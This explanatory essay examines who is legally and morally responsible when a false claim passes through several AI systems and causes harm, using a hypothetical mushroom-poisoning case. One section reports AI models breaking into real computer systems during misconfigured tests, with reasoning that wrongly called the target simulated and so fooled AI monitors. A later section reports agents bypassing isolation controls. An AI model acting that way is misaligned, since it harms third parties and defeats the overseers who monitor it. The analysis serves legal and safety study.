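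In *Holmes*, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith imagined a patient who falls ill after losing 70 of 100 units of nerve cells. He thought a chemical that destroyed 35 of those units had clearly contributed, but he was less sure about one that destroyed a single unit. Each copying site supplied one page in five, which seems more than negligible. If there had been 500 copies, each site's operator could have called its share trivial, as each mill owner in *Warren v. Parkhurst* could have done.

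The law here is unsettled. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a commentary on *Holmes*, notes that the court left open how to treat an indivisible injury with several wrongdoers, one with overdetermined causes, and one with several independent causes that were nobody's fault. The copying sites present the first two situations at once. According to vLex's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others*, the UK Supreme Court accepted in a Covid-19 insurance dispute that an event could be a cause without being necessary or sufficient by itself. But LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal has since kept material contribution within narrow limits in injury claims.

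### When nobody can tell which contributor did it

The widest English exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk.

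Lawyers have tried to extend this rule, mostly without success. In the *Rehman* case, the families of 23 care-home residents who died of Covid-19 argued that government policy and poor precautions had put more virus into the air, but accepted that they could not trace any infection to that additional virus. Davison ended the Covid-19 part of the claims in January 2026. As CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* explains, material contribution requires a contribution to the injury itself, not just to the risk of it. *Fairchild* did not help the families either: "Their difficulty is not, in truth, scientific impossibility; it is lack of evidence."

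This distinction matters for an answer engine that stops reading once two pages agree. Suppose D kept no record of the pages its engine opened. The reader could show that every copy made the false answer more likely, but not which copy the engine used. A log would have shown which one, so the reader lacks evidence in the same way the families did. A claim against the copying sites would probably fail. If the engine instead always counts all five pages, the reader can rely on material contribution and does not need *Fairchild*.

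American law is more favorable to the claimant here. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose pellet it was, so California's highest court required each hunter to prove that it was not his. The Third Restatement has the same rule, but only if the claimant sues everyone who may have caused the harm and proves that they were all careless. The reader would therefore have to find the owners of all four copying sites.

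### From factual cause to legal cause

Courts use several overlapping rules to decide which factual causes are also legal causes, and the best known concerns foreseeability. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The Privy Council, a court in London, held that those responsible for the ship were not liable for the fire because they could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

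Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, and the explosion burned him. His claim succeeded because the workers who had left the lamp there could have foreseen burns, though not an explosion. Company A therefore did not need to foresee this mushroom or this botanist, only that invented advice about wild food could make someone ill.

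The harm must also fall within the risk that made the conduct careless. In *South Australia Asset Management v York Montague* (1996), Lord Hoffmann imagined a doctor who wrongly tells a mountaineer that his bad knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition and suffers an injury that has nothing to do with the knee. He would not have gone without the doctor's mistake, but the doctor is not liable. Likewise, if the reader had tripped over a root and broken an ankle while looking for the mushroom, none of the four companies should pay for the injury.

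Finally, a later act by someone else or by nature, called an intervening act, may free an earlier contributor from liability. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island at night while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. Although the offenders had acted deliberately, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, because the supervisors should have expected and prevented such an escape.

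### The UK Legal Statement

On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on unintended harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it to explain the current private law of England and Wales. It does not bind courts, but judges may well follow it, since they have often cited the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

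Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the drafters start from the fact that AI has no legal personality. An AI system therefore cannot be liable, and a court must choose among the people and companies behind it. This also limits vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. B may have to pay for the harm if an employee carelessly publishes an article, but A's model is not an employee and cannot commit a wrong.

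Some organizations owe a duty that they cannot pass on. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) gives the drafters' example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If the tool is defective and a patient suffers, the trust is liable and must then try to recover money from the developer. A hospital whose suppliers' systems put a wrong dose into a patient's file would probably be in the same position. None of the companies in the mushroom case has an obvious duty of this kind.

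A might argue that its model's unpredictable choice broke the causal chain between A's work and the harm. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the drafters respond by comparing an autonomous system with a child. An adult whose carelessness made a child's act possible usually remains responsible, even if the child acted deliberately. In the January 2026 draft, the drafters had considered whether newly learned behavior could break the chain, much as a freak natural event can. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, they expected courts to be slow to accept this.

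The final version states more firmly that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from a system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on what the system can do and how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it. Unforeseeability would be a poor excuse for A, because developers and their critics publish figures on how often models invent facts.

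Lawyers interpret this passage differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that more autonomy makes a developer more likely to be liable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UKJT also expects courts to struggle to impose liability at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both can be right, because a company that releases a highly autonomous system has more reason to expect surprises, even though a particular surprise may be unprecedented.

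The comparison with a child works well for a company's own system, but it doesn't settle what happens when another company, run by competent adults, comes between the system and the victim.

Deliberate misuse usually breaks the chain of causation. The drafters compare an AI developer with a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers commit violent crimes but is not normally liable for them. The exceptions are when the system is obviously dangerous or when the company could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused AI model could do much more widespread damage than a knife.

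If B's owner had planted the mushroom claim to poison people, A would probably not be liable, because its general-purpose model is like the knife. D would be in a weaker position, because it controls what its engine accepts as confirmation, and Ray and Germain have shown how easily a planted page can reach an answer engine.

### Gaps in the evidence

Courts can sometimes interpret missing evidence in the claimant's favor. Mandagere cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which the Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's breach of duty made proof difficult. The UKJT suggests doing the same when an AI developer should have recorded certain inputs and did not.

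In a chain of separate companies, however, the missing record often belongs to a company other than the defendant. If the reader sues A, but B deleted the request that produced the article, *Keefe* gives no reason to hold the gap against A, because A did not create it. The rule is most useful against D, whose own logs would show how its engine reached the answer.

Experts may be able to fill other gaps by experiment. The drafters expect them to run a system with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results. If D had kept the same version of the model, an expert could put the reader's question to D's engine again with one page removed, then with all four copies removed. The drafters also suggest that courts might extend *Fairchild* to systems too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened. After *Rehman*, that seems optimistic unless the claimant can show that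 better records would not have solved the problem.

Even a court that is willing to infer causation needs evidence to infer it from. In asbestos cases, claimants must still prove that they were exposed, and LexisNexis' *Mesothelioma claims in England and Wales* (2026) treats a recent decision as an example of inference turning into conjecture. The reader would similarly have to prove that a page was available to D's engine when it answered. The difficulty of proving causation seems to leave a real gap in liability when a chain's records are spread among unconnected parties, although Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the "liability gaps" people had asked about were more theoretical than real.

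### Does B's decision to publish unread free A?

B could have read the article at any time, and A cannot supervise every customer of a general-purpose model. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer, which came in an opaque bottle. Lord Atkin limited the manufacturer's duty to goods that reach the consumer "with no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". That limit would not cover A's text, because B could inspect it, as publishers are supposed to do. A&O Shearman also reports the UKJT's view that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

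The reader can reply that writing articles is among the most foreseeable uses of a writing model, and that content farms make money by publishing them unread. Later courts have asked whether a manufacturer could reasonably expect an inspection, not just whether one was possible. If A should have known that nobody would check, then unread publication is one of the risks that made the model's fabrications dangerous, and it would be strange for A to escape liability because that risk came about. The Second Restatement states the general rule that someone's later act does not relieve a negligent person of liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the conduct negligent.

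The reader has the stronger argument on causation, because B was careless but did not know that the claim was false. That would change if B had known. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a badly hardened chisel splintered and injured a worker's eye. The company that had hardened it was not liable, because the employer already knew the chisel was dangerous and had kept it in use.

A has better defenses than contesting causation. It can argue that it owed no duty to readers it could not identify, or that it took reasonable care, since even well-made models sometimes invent facts.

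### Does D's retrieval free B?

Four site owners, C's index and D's engine stand between B's page and the reader. B's page alone would not have satisfied D's rule, and D presented the claim as its own statement to someone who may never have visited B's website. B can say that it published a poor article for its own visitors and that other companies turned it into confident advice.

English law has dealt with dangerous objects passed from person to person since *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market, where it landed on a stall. A bystander threw it away, and it landed on another stall. The stallholder there threw it again, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court held Shepherd liable, although two other people had thrown the firework after him.

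Those two acted in an instant to protect themselves and the goods around them, whereas the copying sites had time to decide and republished the article to make money. B could reasonably argue that the sites' conduct was more of an independent choice. But nobody at D chose to repeat the claim. An automatic system collected it from the public web, as such systems routinely do, and B wanted search engines to find its pages.

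The comparison with a child also extends to a stranger's system. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left horses unattended in a busy street, and a boy threw a stone at them. The horses bolted and injured a policeman who tried to stop them. The horses' owners were liable even though they had no connection with the boy, because mischief by a child was the kind of thing that made it careless to leave the horses there. B can predict a search crawler at least as easily as the driver could have predicted that mischief.

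So D's retrieval probably does not relieve B of responsibility. That could change if someone told D that the claim was false and D let the engine keep repeating it. Under the reasoning in *Taylor v Rover*, D's decision to continue with that knowledge could become the only legal cause of any later poisonings.

B may still avoid liability if it owed no duty of care. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate, so the claim failed without any dispute about legal cause. A&O Shearman notes that English courts are also very reluctant to find a duty to an indefinite class of people.

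### Does the reader's trust free D?

Most adults know that some wild mushrooms are deadly, and D may have displayed a notice that its answers can be wrong. A claimant's own unreasonable act can break the chain of causation. In *McKew v Holland* (1969), an employer's carelessness had left a man with a leg that sometimes gave way. It did so as he went down a steep staircase without a handrail or anyone's help, and he broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable for the second injury.

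But McKew knew about his leg, while the reader did not know that the mushroom was poisonous. D's engine had called it edible and repeated a story that discredited the botanist who warned against it. People use an answer engine intending to rely on its answers, so D can hardly call that reliance unexpected.

The more realistic argument for D is contributory negligence, which reduces damages when claimants are partly at fault. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT gives the example of a driver who follows a route planned by AI despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A reader who saw a specific warning beside D's answer and ignored it would be in a similar position. The defence can never remove liability entirely, and Mills & Reeve add that courts are less likely to blame people who use AI outside business.

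C is the easiest of the four companies to excuse. Although its index was a but-for cause, a claimant would first have to show that storing five ordinary pages was careless.

### How Germany would decide

German law reaches similar results in a different way. Under section 823 of the Civil Code, anyone who carelessly and unlawfully injures another person's body or health must pay for the damage. Courts begin with a but-for test that treats all necessary conditions as equal. They then exclude conditions that could lead to such a harm only in very unusual circumstances. This rule is called adequacy, and the Federal Court of Justice applied it in 1951 to an accident at a canal lock. Courts also ask whether the duty the defendant breached was meant to prevent this kind of harm.

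B would probably cite a 1972 case in which a driver caused an accident that blocked a road, and impatient motorists drove around it over the footpath and cycle path. The city sued the first driver for the damage to the paths. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim because the motorists had decided for themselves to drive there. The copying sites also decided for themselves to republish B's article. However, the duty to drive carefully does not exist to keep other drivers off a footpath, whereas a duty to check health advice would exist to protect people who might follow it. If B owed such a duty, the copying should not relieve B of responsibility.

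German law is also more generous to claimants than English law when a log is missing. Under section 830 of the Civil Code, if several people each acted in a way that could have caused the damage and nobody can determine which of them did, each is responsible. The claimant still has to show that each of them acted wrongfully.

| Question | England and Wales | US Restatements | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
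| Is each of four redundant copies a factual cause? | Perhaps, by material contribution | Yes, under the Third Restatement | Probably, because the harm depends on the copies together |
| What if nobody can tell which copy the engine used? | The claim against the copying sites probably fails | Each site must prove that it was not the cause, if the reader sues them all | Each site is liable, if all acted wrongfully |
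| Does a later careless act free an earlier contributor? | Usually not, if the act was likely | Not if the act was one of the risks that made the earlier conduct careless | Not if the earlier duty was meant to prevent its results |

In the United States, a jury often decides both factual and legal cause, so two trials of the same poisoning could end differently. A California statute bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

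No court appears to have applied these rules to a false statement that passed through several unrelated AI systems and injured someone. The UKJT found no English case that applied negligence to any AI failure. A judge in the mushroom case would therefore have to decide whether one company's answer engine can be an intervening act that frees another company. The judge would also have to decide whether a site that automatically copies an article owes any care to people who read the claim elsewhere, and whether an opaque model creates a scientific impossibility or only a lack of evidence.

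Courts have also not had to decide whether four machine-made copies of one article are four contributions or part of a single one. If a court treated everything that followed from B's article as B's contribution, B would be liable for all five pages and the copying sites for none. That would match how the error spread, but it would also reward the sites for copying, since a site that had asked A's model for its own article on the mushroom would count as a separate contributor.

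## Does it make sense to say that the AI caused the harm?

California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI system began as a bill by Maggy Krell, a member of the State Assembly. When the governor signed it, she promised accountability "in cases where AI causes harm", according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. So Krell says that AI causes harm, while her law stops companies from using much the same sentence as a defense. She isn't contradicting herself, because the sentence can mean at least four things:

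- One thing, "the AI", did the damage.
- A particular AI system was one of the causes.
- An AI system is to blame.
- AI is a kind of hazard, as alcohol is, and leads to more harms of this sort.

Krell presumably means that AI is a hazard, and her law targets companies that shift blame to a machine. Each meaning of "the AI caused the harm" needs different evidence, and not all of them are true in the mushroom case.

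### Which AI?

The phrase "the AI" implies a single, obvious system. In the mushroom case, A's model invented the claims, four rewriting tools reworded them, and D's engine repeated them to the reader. "The AI caused the poisoning" is therefore too vague to be true or false until the speaker says which system they mean.

Context often makes clear which system "the AI" refers to. "The dog bit me" is clear enough in a town full of dogs, and when the reader says "the AI caused the harm", the reader has dealt with only one AI system, D's engine. The botanist might find B's page first, and would then mean A's model. These are different claims, since D's engine invented nothing and A's model never advised the reader. If a newspaper prints the sentence, one lawmaker may take it to mean writing models and propose tests for them, while another may take it to mean answer engines and propose warning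 labels.

"The AI" could also mean the whole chain. That is reasonable for a team of agents that one company runs and can switch off, but no single company runs the mushroom chain. A's model connects to the copying sites only through B's owner, who decided to publish unread text. Calling the whole chain "the AI" would therefore mean counting a person as part of the AI.

### One cause among several

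It is much better to say that A's writing model was *a* cause of the poisoning. This rests on two premises, that the model produced the false claim and that the harm depended on it, and both are true. D's engine was also a cause, and so was each rewriting tool if we use a test that allows for redundant causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the NESS test and asks only whether something was *a* cause, which avoids arguments about which cause was most important.

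A tool can cause harm without being responsible for it. A failed brake can cause a crash, for example, and an investigator who looked only at the driver would never find it. *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Krell's bill, describes AI systems as "tools used by human beings", but they can still be causes. Many people will object that a machine is only an instrument, and that nobody says a pen caused a libel. The pen is a poor comparison because any other pen would have written the same libel, whereas another model might have responded "I don't know".

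Saying that an AI system caused the harm is informative when we specify an alternative to that system. The harm would not have happened if A's model had admitted ignorance, or if D's engine had recognized copies, and companies A and D could have built those alternatives. The causal claim can seem trivial because the harm depended just as much on the electricity supply, but nobody proposes an answer engine that runs without electricity.

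In practice, people hear "cause" as an accusation. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word. Porter and colleagues think the worry is overstated, because being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for being to blame.

### A faulty test and a reckless model

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was given a fictional hacking exercise and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the error was in an outside company's test environment.

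In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for part of the simulation. It revised that account in September after a longer analysis, concluding that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued the task even when this could do harm. It called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

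Both the misconfiguration and the models' conduct pass the but-for test. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection would have done no damage if the models had left other people's systems alone.

Anthropic tested the models' causal role by restarting them from chosen points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorized it. Outsiders usually can't run such experiments on a real answer engine.

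The misconfiguration alone probably doesn't explain the break-ins. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These rates should be similar if any model would have done the same. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior, but Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate incident that involved no misconfiguration, where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

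The reruns also show that "the model did it" is ambiguous. It can mean that the model carried out a particular break-in in a single run, or that the model tends to do such things, which takes many runs to establish. A third model, used for internal research, stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns from the same record, so its restraint may have been luck.

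None of this settles who is to blame. Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a tendency in a model's behavior, but in criminal law the word describes a person's state of mind. Human decisions are also part of the explanation. The test instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards of released products, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on one of those products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

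Another result resembles the mushroom case. Anthropic tried new monitoring programs on the records, and those that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning falsely described the environment as simulated, and the monitors, also AI systems, accepted this as evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testing organizations such as METR have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to control test models.

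### What blame requires

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had control, meaning they could have acted differently. They must have known, or been able to foresee, what their act might lead to. And they must be able to answer for the act, by understanding the criticism and giving their reasons.

A's writing model does badly on all three. It might have produced different text from the same request, as the open model did when it gave three different birthdays for Kalai, but chance variation is not control. It had little information about the botanist's record, and so little basis for foreseeing anything. If B asked why it had reported a conviction, it would produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation might have no connection to whatever produced the claim. Anthropic met the same problem when it questioned Mythos 5 about the break-in. The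 model's answers were inconsistent, and it acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them.

Porter and colleagues separate four senses of responsibility, adapted from Hart. They divide the moral sense into two parts. An act is attributable to someone who did it voluntarily and could foresee the consequences. That person is also accountable, and deserves blame, if the act fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. Applied to the mushroom case, their scheme gives these results:

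| Sense of responsibility | A's model and D's engine | Companies A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: being one of the causes | Yes | Yes |
| Role: having tasks or duties | Tasks only | Tasks, and legal and moral duties |
| Legal liability: owing compensation or facing punishment | No | Possibly, if the company breached a duty to the victim |
| Moral: having acted voluntarily and with foresight | No | Possibly, most clearly for B |

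The "no" in the moral row depends on the premise that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues start from this premise without arguing for it at length. The research model usually carried on with its attack but stopped in at least one case. A critic could cite this as evidence against the premise, but nobody has shown that the difference came from a choice.

### A gap, or too many people?

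The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if the machine can't be blamed, perhaps nobody can. He called this a responsibility gap. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person controls what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways neither could have predicted, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

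Company A seems at first to fit the description. It did not write the sentence about the mushroom and could not have predicted it. But it chose how to train, test and sell the model, and only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, as in the case of the paraffin lamp. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and is not an excuse.

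This reply does not fully close the gap. Suppose A had taken every reasonable precaution and its model still made up one claim in a million. If a reader died because of that claim, A could be a cause of the death without deserving blame. The same is true of a careful driver who hits a child, so the problem isn't unique to AI, although AI may make it more common. The mushroom case is different because B published without reading what it published, and D treated copies of a claim as confirmation of it.

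The opposite difficulty arises there, because there are too many candidates. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and listed three further obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. All three could appear in the mushroom case. A could say that every model makes mistakes, B could blame A's model, and D could point to the disclaimer under its answers.

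The two problems need different remedies. If nobody is to blame, only something like an insurance fund can help the reader. If many people are to blame, it helps more to assign duties in advance and keep records of who did what. Porter and colleagues note that people must be able to perform the duties they are assigned.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human, though that person had little control over the system. She calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Porter and colleagues give the operator in the Tempe crash as an example of the legal equivalent, a "liability sink", though they add that she had certainly been negligent.

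The mushroom chain has no operator, and the last human in it is the reader, so the victim is in the crumple zone. Opening the five pages would not have revealed the copying, so blaming the reader for not checking the answer would mean expecting them to do a task that D, with far better tools, had not done.

### The case for responsible machines

Some philosophers think that artificial agents can bear part of the responsibility themselves. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an agent needs no mind to be a source of good or evil. It is enough that it interacts with its surroundings, changes its state without an outside trigger, and can alter the rules by which it does so. They call such agents morally accountable but not morally responsible, and they suggest suitable sanctions: people can modify the agent, disconnect it or delete it. (Porter and colleagues use "accountable"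 for the stronger idea of deserving blame, so the two papers disagree less than their wording suggests.)

This account is useful in chains because an investigator can ask which system went wrong and correct it without first finding a guilty person. It works less well for redress, because deleting A's model would not take down the five pages or return the reader's 100,000 euros.

Christian List (2021) compares AI systems to companies. We hold a company responsible even when no single employee made the decision, because the company as a whole can pursue goals, weigh reasons and control what it does. List argues that an AI system that could do the same might also qualify as a responsible agent. Porter and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company's moral agency comes from its human members, who act voluntarily. List can answer that a company may make a decision that no member would have made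 alone. The dispute depends on whether such a decision is anything more than the combined acts of people.

List's argument is conditional, and A's model doesn't meet the conditions because it shows no capacity to judge whether an accusation against a named person is justified. Later systems may come closer to meeting them. List also recommends allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their builders have made them capable of moral judgment or someone has arranged to take over the liability. Otherwise, holding a machine with no money responsible would shield the other parties and leave the injured person without compensation.

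### Whom do people blame?

Experiments suggest that ordinary judgments don't closely follow the philosophers' conditions. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read about bail decisions in which a human or an AI system either gave advice or made the decision, then rated that human or AI system on eight notions of responsibility. For the same task, they held the AI system about as causally responsible as the human and blamed it about as much. They assigned humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as obligations.

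People therefore seem willing to blame a machine while thinking that the duties belong to humans. This may be less inconsistent than it sounds if "blame" in everyday speech often means little more than "this is where it went wrong".

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes in which two drivers, human or machine, shared control of a car, and asked participants to allocate the blame. If only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine had both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. This fits Elish's argument and suggests that a jury might be too lenient toward the company behind the machine.

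Both experiments used short invented stories, and participants knew what had gone wrong. In a case involving a chain, jurors would first have to work that out, and most of the people involved would be owners of companies they had never heard of. The results are therefore a weak guide to how a jury would divide blame among A, B and D.

### California's answer

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault (share of the blame) of other people or entities.

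If the reader sued in California, the statute would prevent Company A from defending itself by saying that its model had made up the claim on its own. Company A could still argue that B should have read the article, or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm. The statute creates no new liability, so the reader would still have to prove everything that negligence normally requires.

The ban may not cover every AI system in a chain. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes it as covering AI that the defendant developed, modified or used. D used its own engine, not A's model, so D may be able to argue that A's model caused the poisoning autonomously. This argument would help D little, because the statute mentions only the fault of a "person or entity", and a model is legally neither. D would have to show that Company A was at fault.

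The banned argument will be harder to separate from the permitted evidence. If A says that its model's output was so unusual that no reasonable test could have caught it, that sounds like blaming the model's autonomy, but it is also evidence about foreseeability. According to an earlier analysis that the Assembly committee quoted in May 2025, the bill was meant to rule out the argument that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. Business groups objected that courts might exclude relevant evidence, and in September the Senate added the exceptions. Defendants can therefore still make at least part of the unforeseeability argument.

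No published ruling appears to have applied the section so far. Few companies had tried the defense, which the committee called theoretical and thought had never been used in California. Supporters' main example came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. Both legislative analyses say the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal, in a passage the committee quotes, wrote only that the airline suggested this "in effect". The tribunal rejected the idea and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

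*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on November 16, 2026, comes closer to testing the question. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over two and a half days in July. OpenAI has acknowledged that experimental models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them.

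The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for negligence. The case depends on what OpenAI itself knew about its models, how it tested and monitored them, and whether it misled the public about its precautions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is one of the points that section 1714.46 leaves open, so OpenAI could contest it without using the banned defense. The allegations are unproven. Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

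An AI agent's autonomy can also help a plaintiff, because if a company has a duty to keep control of its agents, their independence is evidence that it failed to do so. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits describe AI agents as acting "without human control" and sue the companies for that reason.

The argument is harder to make where a law requires intent, as the main US computer-crime statute does. According to law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court has decided how to establish intent under that statute when a program broke in and no human meant it to. A claimant may then have a clear cause and a careless company but no one with the required intent.

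### AI as a class of hazard

"Alcohol causes road deaths" is true although no single glass is responsible for all of them. It means there would be fewer deaths if people drank less. "AI causes poisonings" could be true in the same way, and then it doesn't matter which system the speaker has in mind.

To test whether an AI causes harm, we need a comparison. Suppose 30 out of a million people who look up wild mushrooms with an answer engine are poisoned, compared with 20 out of a million similar people who use a plain list of links. The engine is then associated with 10 extra poisonings, a third of the 30. These figures could support a warning label, but we couldn't tell from them whether any particular person would have been safe with a list of links.

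If instead only 10 of the engine's users were poisoned, we would say that answer engines reduce poisonings, but D's engine would still be a cause of this reader's poisoning. A company can't justify a person's injury by citing a good average safety record, though one terrible case doesn't prove that the average is bad.

Saying that "AI" caused a harm can be useful if the same measure would help across all the systems the word covers. A skeptic will say that the class is too mixed for such claims, because a writing model, a search index and a self-driving car have little in common, whereas alcohol impairs every driver in much the same way. But falls are a mixed class too, and doctors count them together, whatever people trip over, because handrails prevent many of them. A duty to report serious incidents might help across AI systems in the same way, but a rule about checking for copied pages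 would do nothing for self-driving cars.

Even for one narrow hazard, the rate depends heavily on what we count. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found only the four known incidents that severe, which involved seven runs, or roughly one run in 69 million. But Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, and most of those records had nothing to do with hacking. In the simulation built to resemble the incident, the rate for the worst model was about 80%. The number of incidents at OpenAI is also in dispute. The state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

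The same choice arises with mushrooms. The risk of poisoning looks negligible if we divide the poisonings by all the questions people ask answer engines, but it could be alarming if we divide them by the questions about wild food where the engine found only copies of one bad page. Company D would need the second figure to decide whether its two-page rule is safe.

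## Who is liable for repeating a false statement about someone?

The botanist lost work because of a false story about a fraud conviction. Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. In common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant communicated the statement to at least one other person, which is called publication. Each publication of a defamatory statement is a separate wrong, so the botanist could sue separately over B's page, each of the four copies and D's answer. The poisoning, by contrast, was a single event at the end of the chain, and the reader has to connect each company to it.

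### Repeating counts as publishing

Under the common law's repetition rule, people who repeat a defamatory statement are liable as if they had made it first, even if they attribute it to someone else. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin said that libel law treats a rumor introduced with "I have been told that" like a direct statement. A repeater who wants to defend the story about the botanist as true must therefore prove the fraud, not just that B's article contained the accusation.

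This puts sites that use rewriting tools at legal risk. In Liu's simulations, most of the models' articles contained the false claim but far fewer endorsed it, and defamation law largely ignores that difference. A copying site that softened the accusation to "some sources report a conviction" would be in almost the same legal position as B. The protection for fair reports of court proceedings would not apply, because there were no proceedings against the botanist.

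The rule also avoids the problem of redundant copies. No single copy changed D's answer, but each site published the accusation to its own visitors and is liable for the harm to the person's reputation among them. Under *Dingle v Associated Newspapers* (1964), an English publisher can't reduce its damages by showing that others published the same accusation.

Some of these sites may have no human visitors. A crawler isn't a person, so if only C's crawler opened a page, the site's owner has probably published nothing in the legal sense. The botanist would then have to show that the owner is liable for what D's engine did with the page.

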